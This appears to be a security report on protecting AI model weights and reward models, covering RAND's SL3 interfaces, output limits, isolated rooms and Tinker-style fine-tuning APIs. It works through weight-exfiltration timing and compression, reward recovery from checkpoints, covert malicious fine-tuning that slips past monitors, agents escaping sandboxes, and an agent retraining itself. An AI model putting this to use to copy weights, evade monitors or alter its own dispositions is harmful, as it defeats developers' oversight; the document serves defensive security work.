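For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model assigns each a probability of 0.5. β is 0.1, and the reward model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0. Multiplying each starting probability by e^(reward / β) gives 0.5 × e^2 ≈ 3.69 for A and 0.5 × e^0 = 0.5 for B. Dividing each result by their sum, 4.19, gives the trained policy model's probabilities, which are about 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B.

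Someone who has both checkpoints but has never seen the reward model can work backwards from these numbers:

0.1 × [log(0.88 / 0.5) − log(0.12 / 0.5)] ≈ 0.2

This is the difference between the two rewards, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the same formula for any pair of answers. The thief cannot recover the prompt-only term, so cannot tell whether the rewards were 0.2 and 0 or 5.2 and 5. The missing term does not matter for further training, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards that differ only by such a term lead to the same best policy. A thief who doesn't know β is not much worse off either, since β scales all the differences equally. The relation also holds for graders that have no weights, and *LaSeR* applies it to a rule-based checker that marks answers right or wrong.

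The training machines hold both the policy model and the reference model for the whole run, so a thief who breaks into them finds everything needed for the calculation. A researcher who fine-tunes through an interface that doesn't give access to the weights is less able to do the calculation, unless the interface reports the probabilities of whole answers under both models. The developer could move the reference model to another service, which would return a probability for each token, or about 8 megabytes of data per round. But there may well be other copies of the same checkpoint.

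In practice, a thief could recover the reward only approximately from the checkpoints. Training stops short of the ideal policy, and the ratio of probabilities is a poor guide to the reward for answers unlike those seen in training. Many developers also combine graders. The BlueLM report describes separate reward models for tasks such as code generation, mathematical reasoning and security policies, and where several of them affect the same answers, the checkpoints reflect only the combined effect. Some training recipes omit the KL penalty, which makes β zero, so the formula does not apply.

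Razin and colleagues provide some evidence on how good such a reading would be. They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models and the same comparisons of answers. One had the usual scoring layer, and the other took its reward from the ratio of policy to reference probabilities. The ratio version was usually worse at ranking answers, including answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated, because it relied more on the particular words. It did about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. These results are only an indirect guide to what a thief would get, because the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and the researchers trained the ratio versions directly on comparisons instead of reading them from a finished reinforcement learning run.

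Another of their experiments suggests that a policy model can reveal a reward it has hardly learned to earn. The task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new networks, the ratio ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, although the model never produced a correct route.

A thief may not need both checkpoints. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reported recovering a stand-in for a model's safety reward from the model's outputs alone. Someone who only wants a stolen model to behave differently also does not need the original reward. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) and *Fight Fire with Fire* both found that whoever holds the weights can retrain the model with a reward of their own.

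### Which reasons for separation hold up?

These points all concern secrecy. A thief can learn what a reward model prefers without opening its file, but learning those preferences doesn't let the thief change them. Separate storage was meant to limit what one theft yields, keep the people who run training from changing the reward, and keep a model away from its own grader. These goals depend on secrecy to very different degrees.

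Limiting the damage from a theft is a much weaker reason for separate storage, because it depends almost entirely on keeping the reward model secret. A thief who has both the policy model and the reference model can already get a rough version of the reward from the ratio of their output probabilities. The original reward model would still be useful to the thief, because it probably handles unfamiliar wording better and needs only one pass through a network, while computing the ratio takes two. Secrecy also matters more before a reward model is first used in training, when no policy model carries any trace of its preferences.

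However, a second store gives attackers a second target. A large reward model contains much of the knowledge of the language model it came from. If the reward model's store is less protected than the policy model's, separating them could make the developer's most valuable knowledge easier to steal.

Inferring score differences barely weakens the case for separating the power to change the reward. Someone who works out that A scored 0.2 more than B is no closer to making B score higher in the next run. To do that, they would have to get an altered file past the second approver or tamper with scores on their way to the training machines, and the signature guards against the latter.

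A separate scoring service could have helped someone notice OpenAI's 2019 sign error, though separation would not have prevented it. Average scores should rise when training works, but that run was driving them down. If a reward group had set an alarm for falling scores on its service, it might have caught the error while the researchers were asleep.

Preventing a policy model from altering its own grader is also still a good reason to store the two separately. Separation can deny the model any way to edit the grader's weights, tests or records, provided that the connection carries only answers to the grader and scores back. No storage arrangement can hide the grader's preferences from the model, and a developer wouldn't want it to, because training teaches the model those preferences.

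A developer with few security staff should therefore put approvals, signatures and closed connections ahead of hiding the reward model. Training no longer needs the reference model once a run has finished, so moving it out of the store that holds the policy model takes little effort and is still worth doing for secrecy. A thief who finds only the trained checkpoint cannot calculate the ratio.

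## What does indirect access to weights mean, and what forms can it take?

Wherever the developer stores the reward model, researchers still have to work with the policy model's weights. The easiest way is to load the weights file onto a machine they control. Indirect access lets them do their work without being able to copy that file.

Under RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, even authorised users cannot read any copy of the weights and must work through interfaces. This would disrupt a lot of ordinary work because, as RAND points out, popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how a model arrives at its answers) breaks the rule by giving users the full weights.

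### Fewer copies, and approval for each new one

SL3 also requires the developer to keep weights in a few centrally managed places. Training, research and customer service can each have a copy, but employees can't make more. The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys must not run anything less secure, and the developer must not share those machines with other companies, as cloud customers commonly do. Under the much looser SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server, and the developer can rely on regular searches of its network to find copies that lack the required protection.

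Developers sometimes need another full copy of the weights, for instance to open a new data centre. Under SL3, several people must approve each request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. They fix the number of copies in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies.

This rule needs some interpretation for reinforcement learning, where the training machines send new weights to the generating machines in every round. Nobody can approve thousands of transfers one at a time, so the approvers could sign off on a list of machines before the run starts, and the training software could block transfers to any machine not on it.

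Such a list would also make it harder for an AI agent to copy the weights to a machine it chooses. In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise organisations to restrict the ways an agent could re-establish itself later, and single out the copying of model weights as a concern.

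### RAND's three alternatives

RAND describes three kinds of interface that would satisfy SL3. Every interface to every copy of the weights must use at least one of them, though a security team may reject any it finds too weak or add its own.

| Alternative | What the researcher can do | What keeps the weights in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: certified functions | Call operations that the security team has checked | Each operation returns too little to rebuild the weights | Repeated calls may reveal more than a single call |
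| B: output limit | Run any code on the machines that hold the weights | A cap on how much data can leave | Small models, partial copies and large numbers of accounts |
| C: isolated network | Run any code and see unlimited results inside a guarded room | No outside connections, and no devices in or out | Guards have to find every hidden device |

The simplest version of alternative A accepts text and returns text, as a chatbot does. The security team has to consider what someone could learn by calling a function repeatedly. Even if a function returned only one weight per call, a program could use it to collect them all. Training needs more complex functions, which are harder to certify.

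Alternatives B and C let researchers write their own code. C is a borderline case of indirect access. People in the room can read the weights, which RAND calls "direct access", but the room's design should prevent them from leaving with a copy.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is a more formal version of the benchmark. Its 262 controls are adapted from NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They address 31 of the more feasible routes of attack, and RAND expects a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The public summary doesn't mention the three interfaces, so it's unclear whether they have changed. RAND (2024) similarly thought developers could centralise their copies of the weights and harden their interfaces within a year, although few had done so.

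The 2024 ideas would fit into the new format. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, adapts the same NIST catalogue to the highest security level. It applies the catalogue's dual authorisation control to operations on weights, and its control on preventing exfiltration to the amount of data that leaves the machines holding the weights.

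### How an output limit works

Alternative B relies on the size of the weights. In RAND's example, a server that holds the weights has two connections. Researchers upload code and data through one, and results leave through the other at no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Their code may do anything on the server, including read every weight.

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works even if nobody recognises the theft. A thief can encrypt the weights or disguise them as test results, but can't get more bytes out by doing so. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. This holds only if the limit covers every way out. Before the July 2026 break-in, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents got out through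 the package service. The limit also doesn't stop code on the server from altering the weights.

How long a theft would take is a matter of division:

months needed = size of the copy the thief wants / (number of accounts × monthly quota)

The size of that copy is

number of weights × bits kept per weight / 8 × share of the weights needed

where dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For example, a model with 500 billion weights fills 1 terabyte at 16 bits per weight. Models still work reasonably well with only 4 bits per weight, so RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would take no more than that. The copy then shrinks to 250 gigabytes.

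RAND suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 250 months, or about 21 years, to remove the 250 gigabytes. The report also recommends a hard limit on the number of accounts with a quota, such as 50. Fifty researchers acting together, or one attacker controlling all their accounts, could remove the same amount in five months.

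That is much faster than RAND seems to have intended. The report's example of a suitable cap on total output is 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 gigabytes for this model. Fifty quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times that cap and enough for two complete copies at 4 bits per weight. Elsewhere in the report, RAND would allow up to 100 people to have this kind of access. If each of them had a quota, the total would be 120 times the cap.

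The hourly limit doesn't match the quotas either. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a server releases about 3.5 gigabytes a year, well within the cap, but a researcher would need about three and a half months to receive a single month's quota. RAND also gives the hourly limit as "about 100 bits per second", when it is nearly nine times that:

400,000 × 8 / 3,600 ≈ 889 bits per second

This equals about 111 bytes per second, so the report may have confused bits with bytes. The possible error matters little, since 250 gigabytes would take about 71 years to copy out at 889 bits per second. The choice between the hourly limit and the quotas matters much more, because the 50 quotas without a cap on the total would give a developer five months' protection against a coordinated theft.

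To keep the total to 10 gigabytes a year, the developer could limit each of the 50 researchers to 200 megabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes a month. A cap on the total is safer than individual quotas alone, because it applies no matter how many accounts an attacker controls.

### Partial copies and smaller models

A thief may not need all the weights. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. RAND warns that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. A quarter of a 1-terabyte model's weights, reduced to 4 bits each, would take up only 62.5 gigabytes.

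The size of the file is also a poor guide because attackers can compress the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) and Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* both found that compression can make stolen weights considerably smaller, which weakens an output limit.

RAND recommends that developers allow for such discoveries by assuming that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they are in memory, and preferably smaller still. The table below shows how much this assumption matters. Its last row is for a reward model with 7 billion weights, the size Gao and colleagues used in their tests of remote scoring.

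| What the thief takes | One researcher, 1 GB a month | Fifty researchers, 1 GB a month each | Total capped at 10 GB a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at 16 bits (1,000 GB) | 83 years | 20 months | 100 years |
| All weights at 4 bits (250 GB) | 21 years | 5 months | 25 years |
| A quarter of the weights at 4 bits (62.5 GB) | 5 years | 38 days | 6 years |
| Reward model at 4 bits (3.5 GB) | 3.5 months | 2 days | 4 months |

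A quota that protects a policy model for decades would therefore protect a reward model for only a few months, even against a single researcher. If both are on the same server, the developer has to set the limit to suit the smaller reward model. This is another practical reason to separate them, since a scoring service can work under a much tighter limit than researchers would tolerate.

Limits on output are harder to apply to small models. If the limit is one percent of the model's size per year, a 14-gigabyte reward model allows 140 megabytes, or less than 3 megabytes for each of 50 researchers. The graphs and test results they need to take away don't shrink along with the model. RAND accepts that limits on output may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous to let spread.

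A slow theft gives the developer more time to notice. If each day of copying carries a 1% risk of discovery, a thief has about a 68% chance of escaping notice for 38 days, a 22% chance for five months, and practically no chance for six years. The 1% figure is only illustrative, and a researcher who stays within an approved quota may be very hard to notice. RAND therefore combines limits with automated monitoring and spot checks by people.

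An output limit could help protect weights even after a break-in. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Text compression can help secure model weights* describes an admittedly speculative case in which a state seizes a data centre by force. If the data centre had an output limit and hardware that destroys itself when opened, the owners would have time to recover the machines before the weights were stolen.

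### Would an output limit harm legitimate use?

The experts RAND consulted had a "heated debate" about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought developers could impose them without significantly restricting legitimate work. Others said the limits would be ineffective and would severely harm that work.

The 1-gigabyte and 17-megabyte limits may have been meant for different kinds of work. Even the smaller one seems workable for many research tasks, since 17 megabytes holds about 4 million tokens of plain text, enough for a month's test scores and sample answers. Interpretability researchers, however, often want a record of the model's internal calculations. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers for every token, the full record takes up 2 megabytes per token. At that rate, 1 gigabyte would cover 500 tokens, roughly a page of text, and 17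 megabytes would cover eight tokens.

Researchers could still do this work if they analysed the record on the server and exported only the result. They would need good tools on the server, and a careless command could use up a month's allowance. RAND expects developers would have to build software that makes communication more efficient and prevents such accidents.

Output caps are much harder to apply to a public service. At SL3, text sent to customers can come under alternative A, which has no cap on total output. SL4 extends the cap to every network connection and enforces it in hardware. Its example limit is 5% of the size of the weights per year, or 50 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. If customers received 100 billion tokens a day at four bytes each, the service would send out 400 gigabytes a day and reach its annual limit in three hours.

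RAND allows for several protected sites, each with its own copy and presumably its own limit. But this service would need 2,920 sites, and a thief with access to many of them could take a different part of the weights from each.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) argues for limits on public services. Because weights are such large files, a developer might be able to cap outgoing data tightly enough that attackers couldn't remove the weights even with full control of the servers, without customers noticing the cap. The argument assumes that a company's normal output from its most capable model is roughly as large as the weights, which a reply in the post's discussion acknowledges and calls reasonably likely. This is more plausible for an expensive model with few users than for a popular chatbot.

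Compression can also help the defender. Ordinary text is generally easier to compress than weights, so *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing a model's answers and lowering the limit accordingly. For the imagined service, tenfold compression would still leave 14.6 terabytes a year. The paper also suggests having customers talk to a weaker model that can ask the strongest one a limited number of questions. The weaker model writes the full text, and a yes-or-no answer from the strongest model carries only one bit. Customers would presumably get lower-quality answers than if they used the strongest model directly.

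Thiergart and colleagues largely avoid the problem by designing for a developer that uses its best models internally, to automate its own research. They keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines with a physical cap on outgoing data, inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Systems that need a lot of data from the model run inside the enclave, which can then send out a summary, or an answer without the reasoning behind it. The design still assumes that the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave the enclave, and the draft requires other controls when the weights are not much larger.

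The sceptics therefore have a strong case about public services and a weaker one about research. Most of the damage to research comes from having to move the analysis to the server, and better tools could reduce that damage.

### Isolated networks

Alternative C relies on a secure room instead of an output limit. Engineers work there on a computer or network with no outside connection. The developer disables USB ports, Bluetooth and any other link, and guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. Inside, engineers can run any code and look at as much output as they want. RAND considers this promising for the research that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive than the other alternatives and harder to scale. It would limit access to 50 people.

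The design assumes that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption for weights. A 4-bit weight has 16 possible values, so a single letter or digit can represent it. At 3,000 characters a page, 500 billion weights would fill about 167 million pages. But the same weights take up 250 gigabytes in digital form, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

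Security then depends entirely on searching people. RAND expects that it may become harder over time to ensure that nobody is carrying some form of digital technology. A single failure would also leak much more than under alternative B. One compromised account with a 1-gigabyte monthly quota can leak 0.4% of the 250 gigabytes in a month, whereas someone with one undetected memory card can take all of it in an afternoon.

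Searches protect research secrets even less, because people can memorise them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of these secrets fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, so an output quota wouldn't stop them from leaking either.

Thiergart and colleagues base their room on the rules for rooms in which US intelligence agencies handle highly sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Shielding stops eavesdroppers from picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off. Each entrance has two interlocking doors and sensors to prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Two authorised people have to be present at all times, so a researcher cannot work there alone, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant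 escort.

Developers can't add such rooms at short notice, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. It is meant to give frontier developers the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Isolation also makes it hard to train a model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange very large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues confine each Weight Enclave to one facility and forbid direct network connections between enclaves, so anything too large for the output limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make training across sites infeasible, and mention a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which couriers synchronise the sites once a day. Couriers would then regularly carry drives full of weights in and out of the facilities. Copy approval matters most here, because the guards would need a reliable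 record of approved drives to tell them from stolen ones.

Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research in isolation, because the software can stay the same. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build isolated centres for running models with existing technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses.

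Alternative C appeals to researchers mainly because it lets them experiment freely, but the SL5 draft removes most of that freedom. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves. Every program, including those for interpretability research, must pass tests and be digitally signed before it can run there. A researcher who notices something odd in a result can't type another command to look more closely unless an approved program already provides for it. Researchers can still run quick experiments on the wider isolated network, but the protected weights are not stored there.

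## Can researchers fine-tune a model without touching its weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but the researcher planning it rarely needs to see them. The researcher decides what the model trains on and how to score its answers, and a server that holds the weights can compute the updates. In 2024 RAND outlined a version of this arrangement that relies on certified functions. Since October 2025 a commercial service called Tinker has offered a more practical version, now for models with up to a trillion weights.

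### RAND's forward and backward functions

The goal of training is to reduce the loss, a number that is low when the model does what the trainer wants. To decide which way to move the weights, the software calculates a gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that number rose slightly. If a weight's slope is 3, raising the weight by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.003, so the software lowers the weight.

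The calculation takes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, data moves from the first layer to the last and the model produces its output. In the backward pass, the software starts from the loss and works back through the layers, calculating the slopes.

RAND suggests offering the forward and backward passes as separate functions. The forward function takes embedding vectors (lists of numbers that represent the input tokens) and returns the final layer's output. The researcher then uses their own machine to compute a loss from this output, with any formula they like, and the gradient for the final layer. The backward function takes that gradient and returns the gradient for the inputs.

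For a single layer that multiplies an input x by a table of weights W, the arithmetic is

output = W × x

gradient for x = Wᵀ × gradient for output

gradient for W = gradient for output × xᵀ

where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. RAND's backward function returns only the second of these results. With it, a researcher can adjust the input vectors or train a small network of their own placed in front of the model, but can't adjust W. To fine-tune the model itself, the server also has to calculate the gradient for W and apply it, and RAND describes no function for that.

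The pair would also move a lot of data. In the earlier example of a training round, the policy model wrote 1,024 answers of 2,000 tokens each. If the vectors at both ends of the model contain 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, each transfer comes to about 41 gigabytes. Each round needs four transfers (inputs and gradients going in, results and gradients coming out), which would take about 22 minutes in total on a gigabit connection. Three rounds would send out about as much data as a 4-bit copy of a model with 500 billion weights.

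An output limit therefore doesn't help here, and safety depends on how much researchers can learn about the weights from the returned numbers. They can learn something, because the gradient for x is a mixture of the weights in W. RAND would give only trusted researchers access to these functions.

### How Tinker divides the work

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, launched Tinker so that researchers could fine-tune large models without managing the hardware. Tinker's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, but the same design would also suit a model whose weights are secret.

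Tinker trains a LoRA, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each weight table W in the model becomes

W + γ × B × A

where A and B are two thin tables that training adjusts and γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. With a rank of 32, A has 32 rows and B has 32 columns, so together they contain 640,000 weights, or 0.64% as many. B starts out filled with zeros, so at first the LoRA has no effect.

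The researcher's own script runs on an ordinary computer and sends instructions to Tinker's servers. The main calls, as Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page describes them, are these:

| Call | What the researcher sends | What the server does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_lora_training_client | The name of a base model | Attaches a new LoRA to it | A connection to the training run |
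| sample | A prompt and the number of answers wanted | Runs the model with the LoRA | The answers |
| forward_backward | Training examples and a choice of loss | Calculates the loss and the LoRA's gradients | The loss and one log-probability per token |
| optim_step | Settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) | Changes the LoRA's weights | Confirmation |
| save_state | A name for the checkpoint | Stores the LoRA | The checkpoint's location |
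| save_weights_external | A name, and encryption keys if wanted | Exports the LoRA in a common format | The location of a file to download |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token. Slightly simplified, a single reinforcement learning update looks like this:

```python
trainer = service.create_lora_training_client(base_model="Qwen/Qwen3-8B").result()
sampler = trainer.save_weights_and_get_sampling_client().result()

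answers = sampler.sample(prompt, 4, params).result().sequences
scores = [grade(a) for a in answers]
average = sum(scores) / len(scores)
batch = [make_example(prompt, a, advantage=s - average)
         for a, s in zip(answers, scores)]

trainer.forward_backward(batch, "importance_sampling")
trainer.optim_step(AdamParams(learning_rate=1e-4))
```

The researcher writes the functions grade and make_example. If the prompt is a programming problem and one of the four answers passes the tests, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The correct answer then has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75, and each of the others has −0.25. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* page gives the loss for each token as

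loss = −(probability now / probability when sampled) × advantage

At first the two probabilities are equal, so each token of the correct answer has a loss of −0.75. Making a token 1% more probable lowers its loss to −0.7575, so the optimiser step moves the LoRA in that direction. For the wrong answers the signs are reversed, and their tokens become less probable. The researcher can also subtract the usual KL penalty from the scores, using the original weights as the reference model, since the LoRA never alters them.

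The base model, the LoRA and the optimiser's state stay on the server, though the researcher can download the LoRA. The documentation is inconsistent about whether forward_backward returns gradients. The reference page mentions them among its results, but the page on loss functions lists only log-probabilities and the loss. A developer building a similar service for secret weights should keep the gradients on the server, because they depend on the base model's weights and the researcher doesn't need them for the update.

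Tinker needs far less bandwidth than RAND's pair of functions. For the same 1,024 answers, Tinker's forward_backward returns about 8 megabytes of log-probabilities, assuming 4 bytes each, while RAND's forward function would return 41 gigabytes.

### Earlier services and use inside frontier developers

Companies were already selling fine-tuning through a server before Tinker. *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts Tinker with services such as OpenAI's, where customers submit data and the provider runs an algorithm it has written. These services suit anyone who wants that algorithm, but researchers can't use them to test a new one.

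These services do show that a company can let outsiders fine-tune a model while keeping its weights secret. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) for GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, and reinforcement learning for o4-mini. Anthropic offered supervised fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, through Amazon's cloud. Neither company offered fine-tuning for its flagship model at the time, GPT-5 for OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic.

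An internal service for a frontier developer would keep the weights secret, as these services do, while allowing algorithms as flexible as Tinker's. The developer would probably have to run it itself, since under RAND's SL3 benchmark no third-party service has access to the weights. It could copy existing services, though. Fireworks AI sells a service compatible with Tinker, and Together AI's *API Reference* describes calls with the same names as Tinker's.

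It is unclear how many frontier developers already work this way. Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker as "the same post-training API frontier labs use internally", but Thinking Machines sells Tinker, and no frontier developer appears to have publicly confirmed the claim. Redwood Research's post gives an "informed guess" that 90% of the researchers who fine-tune models at frontier developers run their scripts on machines with access to the weights. It also mentions that many people at AI companies already knew of designs like Tinker's.

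Both accounts could be true, since a company might build such an interface for convenience and still allow direct access to the weights. The interface would then do little for security. Redwood Research had early access to Tinker in exchange for bug reports, but its guess about direct access is unfavorable to both the product and the industry.

### Can a training interface leak the weights?

RAND warns that code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function and returns the loss could let an engineer easily extract the weights. The danger depends on where the function runs and what it can read. A function running on the machine that holds the weights might read some of them and return those instead of a loss.

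Tinker avoids this by never sending an ordinary custom loss function to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* page explains how the two machines share the work:

1. The server runs a forward pass and sends back the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens.
2. The researcher's machine calculates the loss from them, and the slope of the loss for each log-probability.
3. The server receives these slopes, runs the model forwards again and then backwards, and calculates the gradients for the LoRA.

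The result is exact, because of the chain rule of calculus:

slope of loss for a weight = Σ (slope of loss for a log-probability × slope of that log-probability for the weight)

with the sum taken over all the tokens. The first factor depends only on the researcher's formula and the second only on the model, so neither machine needs to know what the other knows. This is enough for direct preference optimisation, for example, or for a loss based on pairs of answers that people have compared.

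RAND's warning therefore doesn't apply directly to this arrangement. No matter how the researcher writes the function, it can't reveal anything the server hasn't already sent. But the current version of Tinker also accepts some custom losses that run on the server, which saves a pass through the model. According to the documentation, a custom loss always receives log-probabilities. A developer with secret weights would have to enforce that by running the researcher's code in a sandbox that can't read the model's memory, or leave the feature out.

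*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), which RAND cites, found that detailed outputs from a commercial model can reveal part of the model. The more detail an interface returns, the more carefully the security team has to check it. Tinker returns log-probabilities only for tokens that the researcher specifies. Fireworks AI can also return a summary of the model's internal numbers for each text, which reveals more about the model but would be useful for training a reward model's scoring layer.

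Usage limits would help less here than they do for a chatbot. RAND suggests limiting how fast a single account can query the model, for example to 100 tokens a second. At that rate, one round of 1,024 answers would take 5.7 hours. Each round would also output about 25 megabytes of tokens and log-probabilities, so a quota of 1 gigabyte a month would run out after about 40 rounds. Serious reinforcement learning needs far more, so the developer has to rely on the functions being safe no matter how often someone calls them.

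The download call is easier to deal with, because the developer can remove it and researchers can still test the trained model on the server. If every weight table in a 1-terabyte model were like the one above, a LoRA of rank 32 would take up 6.4 gigabytes. It would also reveal something about the architecture, because the dimensions of A and B match those of the tables they modify.

An insider could also try to break into the servers. According to Redwood Research's post, defending them is "wildly easier" than preventing misuse by people who have the weights. That seems right, because a small team can review the server's code, whereas a machine that runs arbitrary research scripts has to be secure no matter what those scripts contain. RAND adds that code with access to the weights should be simple and use as little outside software as possible, and that at least two people should approve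 any change to it. Each new feature that researchers request makes this harder.

### Training harmful behaviour through a permitted interface

A researcher who can't copy a model may still be able to train it to behave badly. Redwood Research's post calls this "covert malicious fine-tuning" when the training gets past the monitors around the interface, and says it is unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect it.

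With supervised fine-tuning, the server receives the text that the model is learning to imitate, and a classifier can screen it. In reinforcement learning, the text may look ordinary because the policy model wrote it, and the harmful intention may appear only in the advantages, which the server receives as bare numbers. With a custom loss, the server has even less information, because it receives gradients without the formula that produced them. Keeping the researcher's function off the server protects the weights, but it also hides from the developer what the researcher is training the model to do.

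Tinker also gives the researcher complete control over the reward. In the code above, replacing `s - average` with `average - s` would train the model towards its worst answers, much as a reversed sign did at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers need this control for experiments, but for models that customers will use, the training server could accept only cryptographically signed scores from a separate scoring service and calculate the advantages itself. The answers could then go straight to the scoring service, and the researcher would need to see only a few of them.

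A training interface makes misuse easier to trace. Someone with direct access to the weights can fine-tune a private copy and run it without leaving a record. Redwood Research's post mentions that they might use such a copy to practise deceiving the model that monitors their work. Through an interface, the developer can log every batch and every answer, test each LoRA before anyone else uses it, and delete it if necessary. A stolen LoRA is also of little use without the base model's weights.

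The same controls could apply to AI agents. Thinking Machines' July announcement, *Inkling* (2026), described an open-weight model with 975 billion weights that had fine-tuned itself through Tinker. Given the goal of writing without the letter "e", Inkling produced its own training data and test, wrote and ran the training job, and loaded the result. An agent can evidently run at least simple training jobs without reading any weights. It could also give itself a new disposition this way, so the developer would want a person or another system to approve such jobs before they start.

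### Does LoRA work as well as full fine-tuning?

If LoRA trained models noticeably worse than full fine-tuning, researchers would have good reason to demand direct access to the weights. The most favourable evidence comes from Thinking Machines, which makes Tinker. Its *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models, trying a range of learning rates for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1.

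The explanation offered is that reinforcement learning conveys very little information. If each answer yields only a verdict of right or wrong, it provides at most one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each then provides

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits

while a rank-1 LoRA for a model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights to store them in. Supervised fine-tuning provides information with every token, and there LoRA fell behind once the dataset was too large for it. It also coped less well with large batches in some settings, and did worse when the researchers applied it only to the model's attention layers, which contain a minority of the weights.

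The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also calls LoRA "surprisingly competitive" in reinforcement learning, and cites an experiment on a model with 7 billion weights in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning. LoRA did less well in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), in which Yin, Wu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics. The model's average score rose from 40.5% to 44.9% with full fine-tuning but only to 42.5% with LoRA at rank 32, less than half the gain. LoRA at rank 1 did even worse, contrary to what Thinking Machines found.

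Different learning rates may explain some of the disagreement. Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best with a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, but Yin and colleagues used the same rate for every method in their main comparison. They found that DoRA, a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, beat full fine-tuning with a score of 46.6%. A developer could offer such variants through the same interface.

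*Judging the Judges* (2026) raises a problem for research on reward models in particular. It compared three ways of grading answers with language models, and tested the resulting policy models on 1,000 prompts:

| Grader used in training | Score after full fine-tuning | Score after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| First single judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| Second single judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Combination of judges | 0.330 | 0.295 |

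The combination was clearly the best of the three graders with full fine-tuning, but all three appeared equally good with LoRA. The paper suggests that the LoRA's limited capacity held the model back, although by Thinking Machines' estimate a rank-32 LoRA should have had plenty of capacity. Whatever the cause, someone who compared these graders only through a LoRA interface would have concluded that the choice of grader didn't matter.

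A model fine-tuned with LoRA can also differ from a fully fine-tuned one when their scores are equal. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA changes the weights in strong new directions that full fine-tuning doesn't produce. Models trained with LoRA forgot less of what they knew before, but what forgetting there was came largely from those directions. The paper predicts that this forgetting will build up when a developer fine-tunes the same model repeatedly. These differences matter for research into how training alters a model's character, because the developer wants to know what its own full-scale training will do.

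LoRA therefore seems good enough for a first test of an idea in reinforcement learning, if the researcher tunes the learning rate. Before a developer acts on a small difference between two methods, or on finding no difference, it should repeat the comparison with full fine-tuning. Most published comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning use models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so their results may not hold for frontier models.

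### Network delays and shared machines

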